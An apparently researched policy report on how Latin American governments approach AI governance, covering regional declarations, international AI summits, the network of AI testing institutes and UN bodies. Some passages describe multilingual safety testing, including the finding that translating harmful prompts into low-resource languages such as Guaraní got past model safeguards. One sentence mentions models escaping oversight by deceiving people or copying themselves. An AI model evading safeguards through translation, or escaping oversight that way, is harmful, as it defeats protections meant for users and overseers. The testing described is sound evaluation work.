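Opponents of data centres object most strongly to their use of water. Many centres cool their machines by evaporating it, often in places that are already dry. Google's original design for a second site near Santiago, in Cerrillos, would have used up to 169 litres a second during a long drought. Residents campaigned against it, a Chilean environmental court ordered a new assessment of the effects of climate change, and in 2024 Google said it would start again with air cooling. There have been similar protests in Querétaro, which is also short of water, and in Ceará the Anacé Indigenous people have demanded consultation over the ByteDance project.

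Companies reply that newer centres recirculate their cooling water, and water use would be low under a strict limit. A centre running constantly at 300 megawatts would use about four litres of water a second under Redata's limit, compared with about 150 at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common industry average. But closed cooling usually uses more electricity, and generating that electricity may consume water elsewhere.

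Nationally, Brazil is well placed to power data centres. Nearly 90 per cent of its electricity comes from renewable sources, and the grid operator often orders wind and solar farms in the north-east to cut output because the lines cannot carry it all. A data centre nearby could use some of that power, but it would also run at night and on windless days, when it would draw on the same grid as everyone else. Buying enough wind power to match its annual consumption would not solve this. Redata required only that contracted electricity come from clean sources. A stricter condition would require companies to match their demand with clean power hour by hour, or to reduce it when the grid is short.

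## Regional declarations

A government that sets tough conditions for a data centre may lose the project to a neighbour, and a developer can ignore a demand from one small market more easily than one from twenty. Latin American ministers have therefore tried to act together on AI. Since October 2023 they have signed a series of declarations and created a working group to carry them out. The declarations are not binding, and most of their commitments apply to governments rather than companies.

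### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

Chile hosted the first summit on 23 and 24 October 2023, with support from UNESCO and the development bank CAF. Twenty of the region's 33 states signed the declaration, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Cuba, according to InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) reported that CAF wanted the region to work as a bloc on AI policy.

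In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), ministers agreed to start analysing whether their countries needed new legal frameworks for AI. They also saw advantages in coordinating their positions abroad and sharing computing capacity. They came closest to making a demand on developers in the preamble, where they stated that private companies share the responsibility for respecting human rights. They called due diligence, which means looking for harmful effects and taking steps to prevent them, a minimum ethical standard, but they left the details to each country's law and attached no reporting duty or penalty.

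Colombia held a separate summit in August 2024. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) lists 17 participants, including Curaçao, which is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. Mexico, Venezuela, Bolivia, El Salvador and Nicaragua are not on the list. Cuba entered a reservation to a paragraph thanking international bodies, because some of them do not represent every country in the region. Cuba probably meant the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank, since the paragraph names both and it takes part in neither. The participants promised to exchange knowledge and seek coordinated positions in international forums, but created no new body.

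The second summit in the Santiago series took place in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) names no signatories, but Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reports that 20 countries took part. The ministers approved a roadmap, made the working group permanent and decided to hold a summit every year. They also stressed each country's power to set policy according to its own interests, which limits how far any common rule could go.

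Although the summit was meant to be annual, the next one met more than 20 months later, in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. Delegations from over 20 countries attended, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). They approved a second roadmap and again established the summit as an annual event. The Dominican government also announced an ethics code for AI in its public sector, which it planned to adopt by decree, according to Fernández's *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (2026).

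| Meeting | Participants | Who carries it out | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | 20 signatories | Working group led by Chile | Not mentioned |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | 17, without Mexico or Venezuela | The existing working group and other forums | Exchange good practice in building them |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | 20 | Working group led by Uruguay, with UNESCO and CAF as secretariat | Roadmap covers their use of electricity and computing |
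| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 | Working group led by the Dominican Republic | No model testing among the main outputs |
| Madrid, November 2026 | 20, including Spain and Portugal | A voluntary alliance | Build shared ones |

### Frontier models and safety in the texts

Neither the Santiago nor the Montevideo declaration mentions general-purpose models, catastrophic risk or model evaluation. The Santiago ministers called for "safe" AI, but as one of many principles, along with fairness, transparency and privacy. The Montevideo declaration mentions safety once, between ethics and equity, as an area that AI affects. The Cartagena declaration does refer to "general-purpose and advanced" models. In article 5.5, the participants promise to exchange good practices for building them in Spanish and Portuguese, using data that reflect the region's cultures. The ministers in Cartagena thus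 treated advanced models mainly as something the region lacked.

The Montevideo summit's *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) gives a clearer idea of what took priority. It sets out 11 products under five headings, most of them due within 12 months:

- **Governance:** a map of the region's AI rules, a method for drafting new ones and a group on disinformation.
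- **Skills:** a framework for AI literacy and workshops for political leaders.
- **Vulnerable groups:** guidance on gender and a study of racism in AI used for public security.
- **Environment:** a guide to using AI in disaster prevention and conservation, and a study of AI's environmental risks.
- **Infrastructure:** a study of demand for high-performance computing and advice on governing training data.

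The roadmap mentions large language models twice, once because they use a lot of electricity and once because the region lacks the computers to run and develop them. None of its measures would show a government whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

The 2026 roadmap keeps the same five headings. *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI policy database, lists its main outputs, including a regional group of disinformation specialists, an incident response playbook, an online course on gender and a data infrastructure standard. Disinformation has become the leading subject, and the region's frequent elections give ministers a practical reason to focus on it. Luciana Benotti, a language model researcher at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false in what generative models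 produce. If she is right, the playbook can help governments respond to false stories but cannot fix the models that write them. Only the models' developers could reduce the problem at its source, and the listed outputs include no request to them.

Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, welcomed the disinformation group but noted that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the Santo Domingo agreement. Ministers in Montevideo had described their roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty.

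### The working group

The Santiago signatories set up a working group "with a view to" creating an intergovernmental AI council for the region. They chose Chile to lead the group and asked for a meeting in the first half of 2024. The Montevideo declaration does not mention the council. By December 2026, two summits had made the working group permanent, but the region still had no council.

Each government in the group named a contact official, and these officials had agreed on the first roadmap by October 2024. Chile led the group until then, followed by Uruguay, and the Dominican Republic took over for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). But the group depends on UNESCO and CAF, which act as its secretariat and offer technical and financial help. The first roadmap contains no budget and gives the group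 no staff of its own. This suits both institutions, since the roadmap also guides the support they give governments, but it limits the group to work that UNESCO and CAF are willing to fund.

The group's output is harder to determine. Ministers in Santo Domingo credited the first roadmap with progress on regional instruments. Yet two of the products in that 2024 plan, a regional group on disinformation and a study of computing infrastructure, look very similar to items in the second roadmap. The newer versions may build on finished work or replace delayed work. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work in the region, proposed counting how many countries turn the commitments into public policy, which is a better test than the number of documents.

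There is little evidence that the declarations meet that test. Chile, the group's first leader, may soon replace its risk-based AI bill, and no regional method has brought together the very different rules of Brazil, Peru and El Salvador.

### The Ibero-American alliance

The Ibero-American Conference consists of 19 Latin American countries, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. At a meeting hosted by Spain on 3 November 2026, ministers from 20 of these 22 countries launched an Ibero-American AI Alliance, which Argentina and Paraguay did not join, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). A separate ministerial declaration sets 13 priorities for "safe, ethical and responsible" AI, according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026).

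The alliance covers data, models and computing. Each country decides what data it shares and on what terms. Members will develop a common technical base that they can adapt, drawing on existing projects such as Latam-GPT, Brazil's SoberanIA and Spain's ALIA. According to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026), members intend to match users with existing machines instead of building a regional supercomputer. Countries must join individually and contribute money or resources in kind.

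ABC Color puts the voluntary contributions at up to €500,000 a year. One contribution of that size would roughly cover the cost of the whole Latam-GPT project, so the alliance could pay for adapted models and better regional datasets. But because its members plan to build models and share data, the alliance gives them no new way to influence OpenAI or Google.

### CELAC, Mercosur and the OAS

The region's general political organisations have done less on AI than the ministers' summits. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) includes all 33 countries in the region, but it works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat. It also has no regulator or AI programme through which to apply a common rule. In the *Declaración de Bogotá* (2026), adopted on 21 March, CELAC's leaders promised to strengthen it as a forum for political coordination.

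Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, can adopt binding decisions only by unanimous agreement, and most must then be incorporated into each member's law. It has adopted no binding rules on AI. The Organization of American States (OAS), which includes the United States, has published an Inter-American Framework on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence. Governments can consult it when writing policy but face no penalty for ignoring it.

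In June 2024, 30 legislators from eight countries also met in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies to work towards a common position, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Regional Summit of Parliamentarians* (2024). The Latin American Parliament (Parlatino), a forum of national legislators, held its own conference that year and issued a statement, the *Declaración* (2024). Parlatino can draft model laws, but only national congresses can pass them.

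### Why a common position is difficult

Argentina's changes of position are the easiest to trace. It signed at Santiago under President Alberto Fernández. In November 2023 it joined six other Latin American and five European countries in promising to bring their AI rules closer together, according to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023). Javier Milei took office the next month, but his government still took part in Cartagena, where participants agreed to seek coordinated positions and singled out the UN's Global Digital Compact.

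Six weeks later Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, the UN agreement that the compact is attached to (El Cronista, *Argentina sin Agenda 2045 de la ONU*). In November 2024 it was the only G20 country whose parliamentary leaders refused to sign a statement calling for transparent and ethical AI regulation (Buenos Aires Times, *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

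Disagreement over AI agreements may stem mainly from wider disputes, since Milei's government distrusts multilateral commitments in general. At the Madrid summit, Argentina also rejected agreements on student mobility and care work, as Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026) reported. Similarly, when Honduras declared that a 2025 CELAC text criticising American migration policy had "sufficient consensus", Argentina and Paraguay rejected the procedure, according to El Cronista's *Argentina acusó a la CELAC de quebrar sus reglas*. Their objection would have applied equally to any passage on AI in the text.

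The European Union gets around this kind of disagreement because its governments can usually pass laws by weighted majority, and those laws also bind the governments that voted against them. Its AI Act applies in all 27 member states, and the European Commission can fine model developers directly. Latin America's only partial equivalent is the Andean Community, which has its own court and whose decisions apply directly in Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Because it already has common copyright rules, the four countries could in principle decide together whether developers must pay for works they use in training. They would still have to agree, and the rule would not apply in Brazil or Mexico.

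Trade also gives governments different incentives. Mexico sells mostly to the United States, while Brazil, Chile and Peru sell more to China. In a trade framework announced in November 2025, Argentina promised Washington not to discriminate against American digital services. That commitment gives Argentina a reason to avoid regional statements that single out American companies. But trade cannot fully explain governments' positions, because Mexico depends on the American market far more than Argentina does and was still among the 20 countries that launched the Madrid alliance.

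### What declarations can still do

Leaders have found that they can work around a dissenting government by letting it opt out of part of a declaration. In 2024 the Ibero-American summit in Cuenca, Ecuador, closed without an official declaration because Argentina alone would not support the text, according to Primicias' *"Hubo posiciones diferentes entre países", dice Canciller de Ecuador* (2024). Two years later in Madrid, governments could dissociate themselves from particular points, so Colombia and Costa Rica rejected a passage on coercion but stayed in the AI agreement. Dissenters are not bound by the points they reject, which matters less for a shared dataset than for a rule that a developer could avoid by moving to Argentina.

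Shared templates are the most realistic product of regional declarations, since a country can adopt one without asking anyone else. At Madrid the ministers endorsed common standards on data protection, written by the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a forum of national authorities. The standards are not binding, but a small country can copy them into its own law. In May 2023 the network's members announced a coordinated inquiry into ChatGPT, a rare case of regulators acting together on a frontier developer. The inquiry covered matters such as the legal basis for using people's data and the protection of minors. The network cannot fine OpenAI, so a penalty would have to come from a national authority.

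The working group could do something similar for frontier models. The first roadmap already called for a method of drafting AI rules and supervising compliance. That method could include a model clause requiring developers to hand over the safety documents they already prepare for the EU or California. Each country could adopt the clause separately, and a developer would face one request instead of many.

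Voting together could also give the region influence, because it has 33 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. Cartagena shows that a promise to vote together can fail quickly, but also that a majority can usually continue without a government that leaves.

Joint procurement would give the region more direct influence over companies, but no group of Latin American governments has yet bought AI services this way. There is a working precedent in public health. Since the late 1970s, the Pan American Health Organization has run a fund through which countries in the Americas buy vaccines together. The fund combines their orders, negotiates with manufacturers and gives small countries the same price as large ones.

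A similar fund for AI could require any developer that wanted the contract to provide test results in Spanish and Portuguese, or to report serious incidents promptly. But vaccines are easier to buy jointly, because every country needs much the same product, while a tax office and a hospital may want quite different software. The health organisation also has permanent staff and money to pay suppliers before the countries reimburse it. The AI working group has neither, and the Madrid alliance's members have promised to match users with computers but have not promised to buy anything together.

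## AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes

Latin American ministers have barely mentioned frontier models in their regional declarations, but some of their governments have signed texts about them elsewhere. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted an international AI summit since 2023. The early summits led nine countries and the European Union, none of them Latin American, to form a network of public bodies that test advanced models. Joining it would put a government in closer contact with the people who test these models, but would not necessarily give it access to the models.

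### Four summits

Britain invited 30 countries to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American countries to attend. Mexico was invited but is not on the list of countries present. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also says that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing their systems.

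Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None of the ten countries was Latin American. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement on severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Chile and Mexico among the signatories, but not Brazil.

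The ministers in Seoul agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They promised to work with companies, academics and civil society on proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit. Chile and Mexico thus endorsed a more specific account of frontier risk than either Chile's AI bill or the Mexican Senate commission's draft contains.

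The Paris statement of February 2025 dealt mostly with inclusion and sustainability and did not include the thresholds. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed it. The signatories included Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

India's summit in February 2026 was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It drew far more of the region. The list of endorsers published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes 13 Latin American and Caribbean states: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. Argentina and Uruguay are missing. The United States endorsed the text, so Argentina was not simply following Washington.

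President Lula attended the summit, and his foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, called for global AI governance, saying "we cannot repeat the mistakes of the past", according to Udaya News. But the declaration does not mention frontier models. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and did not commit to any tests or limits. Participation from the region was wider than at any other summit, though this one placed the fewest demands on developers.

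| Summit | Latin American and Caribbean signatories | Frontier models in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Brazil, Chile | Possible catastrophic harm; developers responsible for testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Chile, Mexico | Examples of severe risks; promise to work on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Include Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | No thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 13 states | Not mentioned |

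Frontier developers made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, one of them on testing models in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). This testing could help Latin America, but the companies decide which languages to test and how.

Each country invited to the Bletchley summit may also nominate one member of the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on advanced AI and its risks. The panel advises the report's chair, and its members promote the findings at home. According to a July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil chose André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo. Chile chose Raquel Pezoa of the Federico Santa María Technical University, and Mexico chose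 José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of LobsterTel. Colombia, Peru and Argentina have no nominee, so they cannot comment on drafts through the panel.

### The Network and how Kenya joined

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), signed by ten countries and the EU, set out the plan to link such institutes. The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

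In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the network's work more narrowly. Members mostly develop and compare ways of testing models.

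The Network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators, who test models they did not build. It explains how to choose a test, make results comparable with other evaluators' results, keep proper records and draw out a model's full ability, which a careless tester can easily underestimate. The Network still had the same ten members, and no Latin American state is known to have joined since.

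Kenya became a founding member of the Network six months after the Seoul Statement of Intent, which it had not signed. Like Chile, it had attended Bletchley and signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. It also had a technology envoy, Philip Thigo, with a mandate to represent the country in international bodies. The UN secretary-general appointed Thigo to an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and InterMEDIA describes that seat as one of the steps that gave Kenya a voice in setting global norms. The Kenya News Agency reported that Thigo spoke for Kenya at the Network's launch.

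The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so Kenya could join with an officially backed office and did not need a large laboratory first. Chile's summit record was as good as Kenya's, which suggests that Kenya gained a seat and Chile did not because Kenya had an official whose job was to seek such seats.

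### How a joint test works

By late 2026 the Network had published three joint tests. The second, led by Singapore, examined whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

1. The institutes chose 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Some prompts were harmless.
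2. People and translation software put the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Native speakers checked the results.
3. Singapore ran the prompts through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using a public toolkit called Moonshot. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests separately.
4. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
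5. Staff at the institutes judged the answers in their own languages. Where they disagreed with the model, the published acceptability rates followed the human judgement.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with results within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user but then gave partial harmful instructions. The testers ran each language once and had few annotators, so small differences between languages may not be reliable. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not enough. For instance, a Spanish prompt about money laundering may need to refer to a remittance shop in Guatemala instead of an American bank.

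The third joint test dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a similar procedure in English and eight other languages, with two models as judges instead of one.

Kenya translated and annotated Kiswahili material in the second of these tests, and in the third it also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running the models in any of them. The paper distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the computing, data, funding and model access behind it. In the 12 African evaluation projects it examined, groups that had authority over design but did not control these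 resources were at most partly independent. A Latin American newcomer could expect to start where Kenya did, supplying languages and local knowledge for tests that others run.

### Gaps in safety between languages

The multilingual test left out Spanish and Portuguese, the main languages of a region of more than 650 million people, because the institutes chose languages their own staff spoke fluently. The EU could have supplied fluent speakers of both, so the network could add these languages without a Latin American member. It is much less clear which current member could check answers in Quechua, Aymara or Guaraní.

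Researchers have found the largest gaps in "low-resource" languages, which have little text for models to learn from. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English prompts into such languages defeated GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time, compared with under 15 per cent for high-resource languages. The 79 per cent figure counts a prompt as successful if any of four translations worked. Guaraní, one of the four, succeeded about 16 per cent of the time on its own. GPT-4's weak Guaraní provided some accidental protection, because its answers were often unusable.

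The gap has since narrowed, but a recent test still found one. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. Translation software produced the non-English versions, and a second model labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

| Language | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 75 | 0% |
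| Tagalog (lowest of the five) | 5 of 75 | 6.7% |
| Swahili and Bengali (highest) | 8 of 75 each | 10.7% |
| All five, including Hindi and Yoruba | 35 of 375 | 9.3% |

If the true English rate were 9.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in 75 would be under one in a thousand, so the difference is not luck. The difference may not carry over to frontier models, which have had much more safety training. The automatic judge could also be less accurate outside English.

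Spanish and Portuguese have far more text online than Swahili, so their safety gap with English is probably small, as it was for most languages in the Network's test. Indigenous languages are the greater worry, and the danger extends beyond their speakers, because anyone can use software to translate a request into Guaraní and the answer back into English. A weakness in Guaraní therefore affects the whole model, and developers need native speakers to find it.

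Latin American universities could test whether AI safeguards hold in the region's languages without joining the Network. The Network's prompts and the Moonshot toolkit are public, and one version of Gemma 2 is small enough to run on a single server. Putting the 699 prompts into Spanish, Portuguese, Quechua and Guaraní would require about 2,800 translations, less than half the number made for the Network's test. The Inter-American Development Bank's study of Indigenous languages examined how well AI uses them but did not test its safeguards in them.

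### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

Brazil has the region's most detailed plan for an AI safety institute. ITS Rio wrote it in 2025 with support from the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a think tank, and partial funding from Microsoft. *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* describes the institute as a technical adviser without regulatory powers.

The institute would do research, including testing models and producing evidence for policymakers. It would also write guidelines and testing methods, mostly by adapting existing ones, and connect Brazilian bodies with each other and with institutes abroad. Enforcement would stay with regulators such as ANPD. If PL 2338 passed, ANPD could ask the institute to check a developer's claim that its model posed no systemic risk, because ANPD lacks the specialists to judge this alone.

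CEBRI wants government, companies, academics and civil society to share control of a Brazilian AI safety institute, and cites the committee that oversees the Brazilian internet as a precedent. It offers two designs, an independent centre and a government body open to outsiders. The independent centre would be harder for one group to capture, but officials would find it difficult to take part formally. It would also need an official mandate before it could represent Brazil in the Network. The government body would let officials take part formally but would struggle to raise money from outside the state.

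The proposal has no budget. It suggests public, private or mixed funding, possibly through an existing research body such as Inmetro, the national metrology institute. It puts the 2024 annual budgets of other institutes at over US$65 million in Britain, $10 million in the United States and $7.5 million in Singapore. Singapore's budget is about R$39 million, while Brazil's national AI plan sets aside only about R$21 million a year for all regulation and governance, so even a small institute would need new money. The price of the stalled supercomputer at Macaíba would pay for an institute of Singapore's size for more than 20 years.

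ITS Rio and CEBRI put "Opportunities" in the name because they think the first institutes focused too heavily on risk, especially existential threats. Their institute would also gather evidence on useful applications and help organisations adopt AI. That could win support from ministries and companies that would not pay for safety tests alone. A body that knows how hospitals use AI would also be better at spotting problems there. But staff who must promote adoption have a reason to play down bad test results. Microsoft's funding adds to this concern, because the company sells the kinds of systems the institute would assess.

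In March 2025, more than 25 people, about two-thirds of them from government, discussed the Brazilian draft at a closed meeting. The summary records a suggestion that the institute narrow its work to safety and "AI red lines", meaning uses that no one should permit. Others worried about duplicating the work of Inmetro, which already researches AI reliability, or of a transparency centre promised in the national AI plan. Participants also suggested that the institute work on regulatory sandboxes, though ANPD now runs one.

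Officials attended the meeting, which is the clearest sign of government interest. The government is not known to have adopted the proposal or budgeted for it.

### Whether joining is worth it

Supporters of membership expect better access to methods, models and warnings. Their case is strongest on methods. The Network's guide is public, but evaluators keep some material private. UK AISI describes a paper by Canada's institute that favours openness but would withhold sensitive material, such as data on chemical and biological hazards and details of successful jailbreaks. Members are better placed to see such material, though other members are not obliged to share it. Members can also shape the guidance. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, and a Latin American member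 could press for tests suited to those of its region.

Access to models is a weaker reason for joining the Network. The multilingual test used models that anyone could download. The British and American institutes have tested some frontier models before release, but under their own agreements with developers, which would not extend to Brazil or Chile if they joined. Members might also hear about a dangerous ability sooner through personal contacts, but this is uncertain because the Network has published methods and test results, not a procedure for alerts.

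The American agenda is a more serious objection to Brazil joining the Network than the modest benefits. The American institute is part of the standards agency NIST, whose *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that its participation is meant to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That would be awkward for Brazil, which is buying computing from the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. China is not a member of the Network. A Brazilian office could still contribute Portuguese tests without endorsing Washington's aims, much as France and Singapore pursue their own priorities as members.

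Cost need not rule out membership. France's institute coordinates existing agencies and laboratories, including the national metrology laboratory, without a new legal body. The American institute is also part of a measurement agency. Inmetro, Brazil's metrology institute, could do the same job if the government gave it a mandate and a few specialists. Chile or Uruguay could begin with an office of a few people. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money first identify the decision a test will inform, then run quick checks and test further only if those find something.

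Trained people are harder to find. Japan's institute had about 23 staff in 2024 and South Korea planned for at least 30, and both countries have far larger AI industries to recruit from. Latin America has strong university researchers in language technology, but few groups that specialise in the safety of advanced models. Two small organisations work on related problems, though neither is a testing laboratory: the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub trains students and early researchers, and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales studies catastrophic risks in Spanish. The 60 or so institutions behind Latam-GPT offer a bigger pool of translators, annotators and engineers, and a government that wanted to join the network could pay some of them to run the first Spanish and Portuguese tests.

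## The United Nations, BRICS and the G20

No Latin American government belongs to the network of institutes that tests advanced models, but each has one vote at the United Nations, as the United States and China do. Costa Rica and El Salvador helped create and run the UN's new AI bodies, and Brazil put AI on the agenda when it chaired the G20 and BRICS. Their work has produced several texts on AI governance, but none that frontier developers must obey.

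### The scientific panel

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or Resolution 79/325, sets out the rules for both. Governments had promised them a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact.

As co-facilitators, diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations and revised the draft until no state asked for a vote. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, presents the consensus as proof of broad support. But reaching it meant narrowing the scope of the panel and the annual meeting. The second revised draft (UN, 2025), published in June, limited only the Compact to the non-military domain. The July draft (UN, 2025) extended that limit to both bodies, and the final text kept it. As a result,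 neither can discuss autonomous weapons, the AI issue on which Latin America has done the most.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general issues an open call, considers nominations from governments and recommends a list of candidates for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot join, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

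The panel writes an annual summary report and short thematic briefs. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which laws to pass. It reviews existing research and has no power to test models or demand documents from companies. Much of the evidence on frontier models comes from their developers, so the panel depends heavily on what those companies choose to publish. The UN expects its secretariat to support the panel out of existing resources, topped up by voluntary contributions.

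The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule, but governments approve its summaries line by line. Resolution 79/325 includes no such step for the AI panel, so the panel's scientists can publish a warning that a government dislikes. However, governments have not committed to accepting the panel's findings.

In its first warning, in June 2026, the panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether the technology acted by itself or people misused it, according to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) adds that the preliminary report found a lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents. The regional ministers' declarations contain nothing comparable.

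Four of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI come from Latin America and the Caribbean, as many as from the United States and China combined. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists their countries as Brazil, Chile, Mexico, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Brazilian and Mexican members, Teresa Ludermir and Carlos Coello Coello, are computer scientists, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The Chilean member, Loreto Bravo, directs the Data Science Institute at the Universidad del Desarrollo, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. Brazil, Chile and Mexico also have nominees advising the International AI Safety Report, another scientific review of AI.

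The consensus of August 2025 broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the annual meeting a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's press summary. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration later that month, so Paraguay's objection was probably not to AI agreements in general. Argentina neither opposed the list nor abstained, so it either voted for the list or was among the roughly 70 states that did not vote.

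Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and asked that developing countries have a fair part in shaping AI governance. Mexico also regretted the vote and praised the balance of regions and levels of technological development among the members.

### The Global Dialogue

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments discuss AI there with companies, academics and civil society. Topics include safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, human rights, open models and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Each year the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who write a non-binding summary.

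Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. López told the press that many governments had been eager to "finally have a say" in AI governance, according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. El Salvador has barred its own AI agency from asking developers for model weights or ordering outside audits. Co-chairing did not require El Salvador to reconcile the two positions, because a co-chair seeks agreement among other governments.

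CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development; the gaps in computing, data and skills; the protection of human rights, and especially of children; and the need for cooperation. All participants, including the companies, could accept these points.

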